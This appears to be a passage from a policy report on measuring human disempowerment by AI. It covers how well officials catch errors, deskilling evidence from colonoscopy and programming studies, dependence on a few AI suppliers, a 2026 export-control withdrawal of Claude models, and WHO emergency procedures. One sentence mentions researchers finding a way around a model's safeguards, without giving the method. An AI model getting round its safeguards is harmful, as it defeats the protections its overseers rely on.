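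AI may also reduce errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation to study this for the US food-benefit programme, though a simulation can't show how caseworkers would behave. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, as long as the chatbots were accurate.

An indicator that treated every automated decision as a loss of human influence would count all such gains as harm. It could also rank agencies in the wrong order. Suppose two offices each handle 100,000 claims a year. In the first, software approves 80,000 straightforward claims by itself, and officials decide the other 20,000, including every claim that might be refused. In tests, these officials catch 90% of planted errors. In the second, an official signs all 100,000 decisions but catches only 20% of planted errors.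 AI's formal share of decisions is 80% in the first office and zero in the second, yet people have far more control over refusals in the first. RAND's coalition metrics would also rank these offices in the wrong order, because the official in the second office holds the only vote.

A better indicator would report the automated share as background and measure control in other ways. Where officials are supposed to review recommendations, the agency would publish the share of wrong recommendations they catch, with separate figures for wrong refusals and wrong approvals. Where software decides alone, auditors would rework a random sample of cases by hand and compare the software's error rate with the officials' rate before automation. If officials used to refuse 8% of valid claims and the software refuses 3%, claimants are better off, as long as they can still get a wrong refusal reversed. Testers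 could check this by planting wrong refusals among the appeals.

The agency being tested should not choose the errors. In the US, inspectors general would be well suited to choosing them, since they are independent of an agency's managers and already audit its records, as the Small Business Administration's inspector general did. No government appears to publish detection rates for its officials, so there is no baseline yet. An agency that began testing now would need several rounds before it could tell a real decline from chance variation.

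## Loss of human expertise

Officials who catch 90% of planted errors this year may catch far fewer in ten years if they rarely decide a case from scratch. Deskilling, the loss of a human ability through reliance on a machine that performs it, would weaken every safeguard that depends on human review. The best-known evidence that AI can cause deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI.

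### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so medicine had a good measure of this skill before AI arrived. Few professions have a comparable measure of their own skills.

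In November and December 2021, the clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial that used the software only on some dates, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time to adjust. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

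Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies performed without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

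The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, including those with AI. Patients who had waited longer may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result.

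Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest initial rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, had the largest falls, of 12.1 and 8.4 points. The fall was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If reliance on machines is a general human tendency, one would expect a more even fall.

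It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

### What happened when doctors gave the AI back

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor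 found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates below are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on other days in the same period | After AI was taken away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | No data |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | No data | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | No data | 36.3% |

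The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Some of the gain seems to remain in the last phase, but the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations then, which raises the average. This remaining gain almost disappears when the analysis accounts for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors did about equally well in all three phases. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

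This offers limited reassurance about the experienced doctors. The confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which would be most of the Polish drop. AI also didn't improve their results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, so the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial can't confirm this because it had no unaided examinations in the middle phase, when any temporary loss would have appeared. The possibility still matters for designing an indicator, because a doctor who pays less attention on days without AI and recovers within weeks has a very different problem from one who can no longer recognise an adenoma.

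Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who trained conventionally. The study used past records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

### Learning a skill with AI

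Experiments can rule out many of these alternatives by randomly assigning who gets AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial, supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme, that gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

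The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for an educational experiment. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

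How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The four programmers who had it write all their code finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the seven may have scored higher because they were already more skilled or more curious.

The trial measured what people remembered minutes after a single short session with an older model, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more damage because they require less thought from the user than chat does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents make people more productive but harm their understanding.

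Other experiments are more encouraging. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) tested 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, about half of whom could use Codex, an early code generator. Those with Codex got 1.8 times as much code right as the others, and did equally well when they had to work without it. A week later they scored slightly higher, though the difference could have been chance. This is probably the best evidence that AI need not harm learning, since it includes a delayed test. After each task they wrote with Codex, the learners modified code by hand, so they could not avoid practising.

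In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for AI more often when it was cheaper to use, and those who asked did worse afterwards. Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users generally improved more slowly if their practice records showed more of a pattern that the study links to AI use. The study found no such association among users who had qualified for elite contests. In both studies, weaker learners may have turned to AI because they were struggling.

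Together, the experiments support the narrow claim that people learn less of a skill when they let AI do the part of a task that teaches it. They don't show what happens over a career.

### When fewer people start

Human expertise can be lost when existing experts get worse or when beginners never become experts, and statistics can miss the second problem for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock–formation gap. Records of AI use show people applying skills they already have, while controlled experiments show whether people form new ones, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

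When fewer people enter a profession, its total size can take many years to fall noticeably. Suppose a country has 10,000 radiologists with 40-year careers, so that 250 retire and 250 qualify each year. If the number qualifying halves, the country still has 9,375 radiologists after five years. A threshold of a 20% loss would not be reached for 16 years, and training a replacement takes about a decade. An early warning would therefore have to be based on the number of people entering the profession.

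Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, the source of the agent-hours figures, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. 华尔街见闻 adds that in an April survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they had cut hiring because of AI.

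The company could be training twice as many beginners as before, even though their share of its technical staff fell, because the company tripled in size. If its technical teams tripled too, then for every 100 people they once had, including 21 juniors, they now have 300, including 42. The share could also have fallen because juniors were promoted, or because a famous, wealthy company can hire whomever it likes. But ordinary companies, which are not tripling in size, would probably train far fewer people if they copied this hiring pattern.

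Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than technical knowledge. People have usually learned judgement by doing junior work under someone more experienced. In an earlier survey by Anthropic (2025), some employees reported fewer mentorship opportunities.

Evidence from the wider economy is thin. According to TechInformed, an Anthropic paper estimated that the rate at which young workers start jobs highly exposed to AI was 14% lower than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and some of those who did not start such jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to education.

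University enrolment could give an even earlier warning, because students choose a subject years before they apply for jobs. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) breaks US enrolment down by major and shows that total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6% in autumn 2026. If computing enrolment fell while the total rose, that would suggest a cause specific to computing.

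A fall in computing enrolment would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) reports a sharp decline in master's students and lists three pressures on enrolment: AI-driven uncertainty in tech fields, affordability, and limits on federal loans for graduate students. The last two could reduce graduate enrolment in any subject. Even students who avoid computing because of AI are acting on their expectations of the job market, and they may become experts in something else. Enrolment is a useful early sign of how many programmers a country will have, but the number it needs may also be falling.

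### Testing an institution without AI

An institution can have skilled staff and still be unable to handle its workload without AI. A radiology department might read 600 scans a day with AI. When the system is off, its 20 radiologists are just as accurate but can read only 15 scans each, so the department handles 300. Testing each radiologist's accuracy would show no deskilling, even though the department loses half its capacity without AI.

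A withdrawal test would measure both. At set intervals, professionals would work without AI, and an examiner would score them against a baseline. The test would also provide the advance check of reversibility that RAND recommends.

Aviation already trains and tests people in skills that automation usually handles. Autopilots fly most of a typical airline journey, but the crew must be able to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly, killing all 228 people on board. US rules now require airline pilots to train in flying by hand at low speed, with unreliable speed readings, and on instrument departures and arrivals. They practise in simulators, and examiners use fixed tolerances. In a steep turn, for example, a candidate for an airline pilot's licence must stay within 100 feet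 of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed.

Aviation also shows that testing only aircraft handling, such as steep turns, can miss weaknesses in other skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator without automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed.

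A hospital could follow the same pattern by having doctors read archived scans, whose diagnoses are known, without AI. This would be safer than switching off AI for real patients, who might lose a benefit. The hospital would score both speed and accuracy, then compare how many scans its doctors can read with how many they would have to read in an emergency. If only 120 of the 600 daily scans are urgent, a department that can read 300 without AI passes.

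The colonoscopy studies suggest testing staff twice, once on their first day without AI and again after several weeks of practice without it. The first score shows how well the institution would cope if the AI suddenly failed, and the second shows whether staff could take over the work permanently. If only the first score is poor, staff need regular practice without AI. If both are poor, the department needs to retrain its staff or hire new people.

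The tests also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 30% to 25%, a hospital would need about 1,250 examinations in each period. A single doctor's rate over 100 examinations is accurate only to within about nine percentage points. So a withdrawal test based on detection rates can assess a hospital or a health service, but using it to discipline individual doctors would be unfair.

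Someone would also have to watch the participants to make sure they don't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers solved this by moving to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

### Which skills people still need

People have given up many skills without regret, as most sailors gave up navigating by the stars once they had GPS. One view is that losing a skill matters only if people need it to judge what a machine is doing or to regain control from it. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, put the case against worrying about the Polish result as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

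The Polish figures don't support that answer. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials do show a benefit, which averaged 8.1 percentage points in one analysis of 20 trials. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that these trials compare AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones by doctors who may already have become used to AI. If being used to AI lowers their unaided performance, the trials exaggerate the benefit.

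The objection is still right in principle, and if AI comes to find many more cancers than doctors did, it would be perverse to keep it out of hospitals to protect their skills. But even navigation by the stars turned out to be worth keeping for some people. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching it in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, because an enemy can jam satellite signals. The navy needs a few officers on each ship who can do it, which takes much less training than teaching every sailor. For most skills, an indicator should likewise measure whether enough people have them and whether those people are where they would be needed.

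If a second AI system checks the first one's work, people still have to decide whether to trust the checker. To do that, they need some cases they can settle for themselves, even though the checker may well be better than a tired human at catching routine errors.

An international list of skills could therefore be short. It would include only skills that people need to judge AI or take over from it, and that would take years to rebuild. The table gives some candidates.

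| Skill | Why people would need it | How to test it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing common serious illnesses | To question an AI diagnosis and treat patients during a failure | Archived cases with known outcomes |
| Deciding benefit, asylum and court cases from the file | To recognise and reverse wrong decisions | Past cases that an appeal has settled |
| Finding and repairing faults in essential software | To check AI-written code and restore services | Faults planted in a copy of the system |
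| Running power grids and air traffic | To keep both working if people switch an AI system off | Simulator sessions |
| Teaching any of the above | To rebuild a skill after a decline | Number of instructors who pass the same test |

Remembering the exact syntax of a programming language would not qualify. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly because anyone can correct a syntax error with a quick search. Mental arithmetic would not qualify either, because calculators are cheap, independent of one another and easy to check.

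Even for skills on the list, a single international pass mark would work badly. Before adopting AI, the four Polish clinics had detection rates of 21.7%, 22.9%, 29.4% and 39.7%, so two of them would have failed a 25% threshold. Differences between patients would make comparisons between countries harder still. Comparing each institution with its own past results, adjusted for changes in its cases, would be fairer, but it requires a baseline from before the institution adopted AI. Hospitals with a register of past results can often reconstruct one, but most courts and benefits offices would need to test their staff before introducing the software.

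## Concentration of dependence on a few AI suppliers

An institution whose staff can no longer do the work unaided can still cope with losing its AI system if another supplier's system can take over. Market share is a poor guide to whether a replacement is available. A bank could depend much more on a supplier with 2% of its market than on one with 90%. Suppose the larger supplier makes the chatbot that drafts the bank's letters, but the bank also has an account with a rival and could switch in an afternoon. The smaller supplier makes the program that checks payments for fraud, and connecting it to the payment system took eighteen months.

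A user depends heavily on a supplier when losing the service would do serious damage and the user could not quickly or cheaply replace the supplier or do without it. The supplier's market share indicates roughly how many users would be harmed at the same time.

### What financial regulators propose to measure

Financial regulators had a head start in monitoring dependence on AI suppliers because they supervised banks' outsourcing long before chatbots existed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot make binding rules for them. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists possible indicators for each aspect of this dependence. The table gives the main ones.

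| Aspect | What a regulator wants to know | Indicators the FSB proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party dependence | How much of a firm's AI comes from outside | Share of AI applications that outside companies supply; share that use pre-trained models; reports of incidents at suppliers |
| Criticality | Whether a failure would seriously impair the firm | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical applications from outside suppliers |
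| Concentration | Whether many services rely on the same few companies | Number of critical services that rely on one supplier or a closely connected group; market shares; exposure to particular countries |
| Substitutability | Whether the firm could switch | Cost and time of switching; relative price and performance of AI services; number of competing suppliers |
| Systemic importance | Whether a failure would spread | Number of systemically important institutions, and share of the sector's assets, that rely on outside AI for critical operations |

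The Financial Stability Board thinks no single aspect of dependence on AI suppliers necessarily threatens the financial system, but a combination could if a service failed. For example, if a hundred banks used the same chatbot to write their staff newsletters, they would all depend on one supplier for that task, but an outage would do little harm.

Switching time is the most useful of the substitutability indicators, but it is hard to collect because a firm that has never switched can only guess how long it would take. The number of competing suppliers and the public rankings of models are easy to collect, but they describe the market rather than any particular user. Even when two models have the same price and score, a bank may need four months to rewrite its instructions, test the new model and get approval from its risk department.

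In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected AI monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Many asked firms about outside suppliers, but few asked how critical the suppliers' services were, and those that did mostly relied on the firms' own assessments. The FSB found little evidence that any authority was evaluating in depth how easily firms could replace their suppliers. Regulators therefore know least about substitutability, the aspect that best distinguishes dependence from market share.

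Even the simplest indicator, the share of models that come from third parties, is hard to define. Some firms that buy a model and modify it report the result as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. If ten banks modify the same purchased model and five report it as their own, the reported third-party share is 50%, although all ten rely on the same company. Firms also have indirect suppliers. A bank may buy complaint-handling software without knowing whose model it uses or whose chips the model runs on.

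The best public figures that the FSB found come from surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of the suppliers that firms named, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly material, or roughly 5% of all their AI uses. Reliance on outside suppliers was therefore growing fast, but mostly for work that firms considered less important. The proportion of highly material uses may be quite different now, two years later.

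Outages also provide some evidence of dependence. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders could presumably have switched to another chatbot. If enough of them didn't during the outage, then losing a service can affect the market even when the service seems easy to replace.

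The FSB followed up in June 2026 with a consultation on twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the last two cover cyber, technology and third-party risks. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) notes that the practices are not new international standards, and advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI and strengthen their management of third-party risk. Comments closed on 22 July, and Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* reported that the FSB planned a final version for the G20 later in the year. Inventories could eventually fill some of the gaps in the data if all firms record the same things. But the consultation is mainly about how firms should manage their risks, so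 even if every firm followed all twelve practices, a regulator might still not know how long any of them would take to change supplier.

### A formal finding about suppliers

The European Union has gone further and built a legal procedure on similar criteria. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology company as a critical supplier to the financial sector. They published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025.

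To designate critical technology suppliers, the European Supervisory Authorities started with the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts, then assessed the suppliers in two steps, according to the securities regulator ESMA's notice *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* gives the criteria as systemic relevance, substitutability, concentration risk and the scope of the services. One of the three authorities becomes the "Lead Overseer" of each designated company, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*.

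This is a declaration because authorised bodies find that a company meets defined criteria, and direct oversight follows. Unusually, nothing has to go wrong first, so it suits a slow process much better than a procedure that waits for a crisis. It also depends on records that firms must keep, whereas most of the AI surveys the FSB looked at were voluntary.

However, the 2025 list is incomplete as a check on AI suppliers. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, along with data-centre operators and specialist financial technology firms, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Leaving them out may be fair, because few banks used their models for critical work when the authorities collected the data. But a bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud may show up in the registers mainly as a customer of Amazon. Overseeing Amazon won't help much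 if the problem is with the model.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they examine mergers. It is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares, and it ranges from nearly 0 for a market of many tiny suppliers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure, here 3.3. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

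If the two largest suppliers run their models on the same cloud company's computers, a failure at that company would take down both, so it makes sense to treat them as one supplier with a 70% share. The index then becomes 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, equivalent to 1.9 equal suppliers.

The right figure depends on the risk being assessed. For an outage at the cloud company, it is 5,400, unless the two suppliers could quickly move elsewhere. For a doubling of prices by the largest supplier, 3,000 is the better figure. If the three largest suppliers are American and the fourth is not, a US government order could remove 90% of the market at once, and the figure for that risk is 8,200. The FSB divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers (chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications) and notes that some companies now operate in several of them. A review body would need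 an index for each layer and probably another for the governments that could interfere.

The FSB lists market shares among its indicators but does not propose this index, and the available data are not detailed enough to calculate it. The British survey's 44% share for the top three model suppliers could put the index anywhere from about 650 to about 1,900, depending on how the three divide that share and how many other suppliers there are. The market could therefore be fragmented or, by the American standard, highly concentrated. The data are clearer for cloud computing, where the top three suppliers have about three-quarters of the market, so the index is at least about 1,875 even if they split that share equally.

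Even with better data, the index would not measure dependence. The maker of the bank's fraud program has 2% of its market, so it adds only 4 points to the total, however much the bank depends on it.

### Computing power by country

Published shares are most uneven for computing power. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Those two shares alone give an index of 5,850.

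The figures show where companies can train the most capable models. The panel adds that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and it describes most UN member states as dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

But a country's share of computing power is a poor measure of how much people use its models. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its learned parameters, and run it on their own servers. China has 15% of the computing power, but Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes users' requests to whichever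 model they choose, so its users are unusually ready to switch and don't represent the whole market.

The shares also omit some suppliers that are very hard to replace. Taiwan has few of the supercomputers, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes most of the advanced processors inside them, so even the country with 75% of the computing power depends heavily on TSMC.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

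In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested substitutability. Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June and received an order from the Commerce Department three days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee, could have access. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

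The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the company restored access on 1 July. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

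Much less is known about what users did in those 19 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic apologised for the disruption and said that all its other models remained available. GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, dropped Fable 5 the same day, according to *Claude Fable 5 Discontinued*, a blog post by the software vendor OutlierKit. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems, because they wanted the models to help them find and fix flaws.

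The consultancy Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to its older models. It told them to decide for each task whether to use an older Claude model or one from OpenAI or Google, and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality. A careful company could have taken these steps, but the advice is not evidence that companies did.

Competitors saw an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model the next day, promising borderless access, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." They conclude that the episode made users around the world lose trust in American AI. They may be right, but Z.ai must have trained its model before the episode, and an advertisement is weak evidence that customers moved. As of early December 2026, no one appears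 to have published figures on how many users switched to a rival, went back to an older Claude model or waited.

Even with good data, the withdrawal would have been a weak test of dependence on a supplier, because it removed only a new product. Hardly anyone can have built a critical service around a model that was three days old, and the older Claude models that people had been using the week before were still available. Users who coped easily in June might have had a very hard time if they had lost access to every Claude model.

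The episode did expose a weakness in the obvious backup plan of switching suppliers. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A company that replaces Anthropic with OpenAI therefore still depends on the same government. It also has little basis for judging how likely another withdrawal is. The administration reportedly finished a framework for advanced models in August and declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is still unclear which models the framework covers.

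Regulators could get better evidence from a planned drill in which a firm switches from one AI system to another. This would resemble the withdrawal tests for human expertise, except that in those tests people work without any AI. An insurer that normally settles 2,000 claims a day might move them all to its backup supplier for a week. If it settles 1,900 a day from the first afternoon, with no more errors than before, it can replace its main supplier. If it settles only 600 a day for the whole week, it can't, even if its contracts allow it to switch.

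A drill by one firm does not test what would happen in a real failure, when every affected firm would turn to the backup suppliers at once. If four suppliers served 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a sector, losing the largest would leave the other three needing two-thirds more capacity. If the two largest failed together because they relied on the same cloud company, the remaining two would have to serve more than three times as many customers. AI suppliers do not keep that many expensive chips idle. Each firm could therefore pass its own drill even though the sector had no way to replace its largest supplier.

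### Whose power is it?

It is debatable whether any of this belongs in an assessment of human disempowerment. On one view, dependence on suppliers is a familiar case of some people having power over others, as when one country relies on another's gas. The June order fits this view well, because people kept control of AI and a few officials took two of the world's most capable models offline in an evening. *Who pulls the plug*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that one government can cut off every user outside the United States at a few hours' notice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating access as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little agency. In RAND's terms, the decisive coalition was very small and entirely human, which is closer to the concentration of power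 that Davidson fears than to humanity as a whole losing influence.

The other view is that dependence eventually also weakens the people who have the power to withdraw a model. The order was easy to give because the models were new and most users had alternatives. Even so, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the government wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If the model had been running a country's payments for ten years, and no other system or human staff could take over, officials would have the same legal power to withdraw it, but doing so would stop wages and pensions from being paid. When switching a system off would do more harm than anyone could accept, nobody really controls it. The United Nations panel is concerned with an earlier stage of the same process, in which the concentration of AI in a few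 firms and countries undermines democratic accountability.

The evidence so far fits the first view better. Supplier concentration measures how power is divided among people, and it can stay low while people as a whole lose power. If ten interchangeable suppliers each had 10% of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be only 1,000, and any user could switch suppliers within an hour. But people would still depend on AI completely if nobody could do the work without it.

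The remedies for the two problems can conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that customers of companies such as Anthropic have access to a capability but never hold the model itself. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model is safe from an order like the one in June, because no one else can shut off its copy. For the same reason, neither the developer nor any government could withdraw the thousands of copies in use if the model turned out to have a dangerous fault.

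For each critical service, a periodic review could therefore report how long another supplier would need to take over, and how long people would need to take over without AI. A benefits office that could change suppliers in one day and hand the work to people in one month depends little on its supplier and could manage without AI if it had to. If handing the work to people would instead take six years, the office could still change suppliers easily but would have no practical way to stop using AI.

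## The WHO health emergency and attempts to use it for slow harms

If a periodic review found that a government's benefits office would need six years to manage without AI, somebody would still have to decide whether that was an emergency. The best-known international procedure for such decisions belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Governments designed the procedure for outbreaks, but one PHEIC has lasted more than twelve years, and health experts have repeatedly tried to use the procedure against harms that build up slowly.

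### From a hospital report to a declaration

The Regulations contain two tests that are easy to confuse. A government uses one to decide whether it must notify WHO of an event, and the Director-General uses the other to decide whether the event is a PHEIC. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the current wording of both.

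An event is "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". National authorities must assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and they decide whether to notify WHO by asking four questions:

1. "Is the public health impact of the event serious?" An unusually high number of deaths would count, and so would signs that a treatment has stopped working.
2. "Is the event unusual or unexpected?" One example is the return of a disease that the country had eliminated.
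3. "Is there a significant risk of international spread?" Linked cases in another country would suggest that there is.
4. "Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?" Past reactions to similar events are a guide.

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza requires notification without going through the questions.

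A government may prefer not to report an event, so WHO can also act on reports from other sources. WHO must ask the government to verify these reports, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.

The definition of a PHEIC is narrower than the notification test. A PHEIC is "an extraordinary event" that must be a "public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and must "potentially require a coordinated international response". If a batch of home-made spirits poisons 200 people in one town, the government must notify WHO because the event is serious and unusual, but the event can't be a PHEIC because it poses no risk to other countries. A disease that kills many people and crosses borders every winter also meets the notification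 test, because it is serious and spreads internationally, but it would be hard to call extraordinary.

Before declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the affected state. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an emergency committee of experts, whom the Director-General chooses from a standing roster. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state can present its case to the committee but can't ask for a postponement. The Director-General alone makes the final decision, but must consider the committee's advice, the state's information, the four notification questions, the scientific evidence and the risks to health and international traffic.

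Directors-General have almost always followed the committee's advice. The exception came in July 2022, when the Director-General declared a PHEIC for mpox although nine members opposed it and six supported it.

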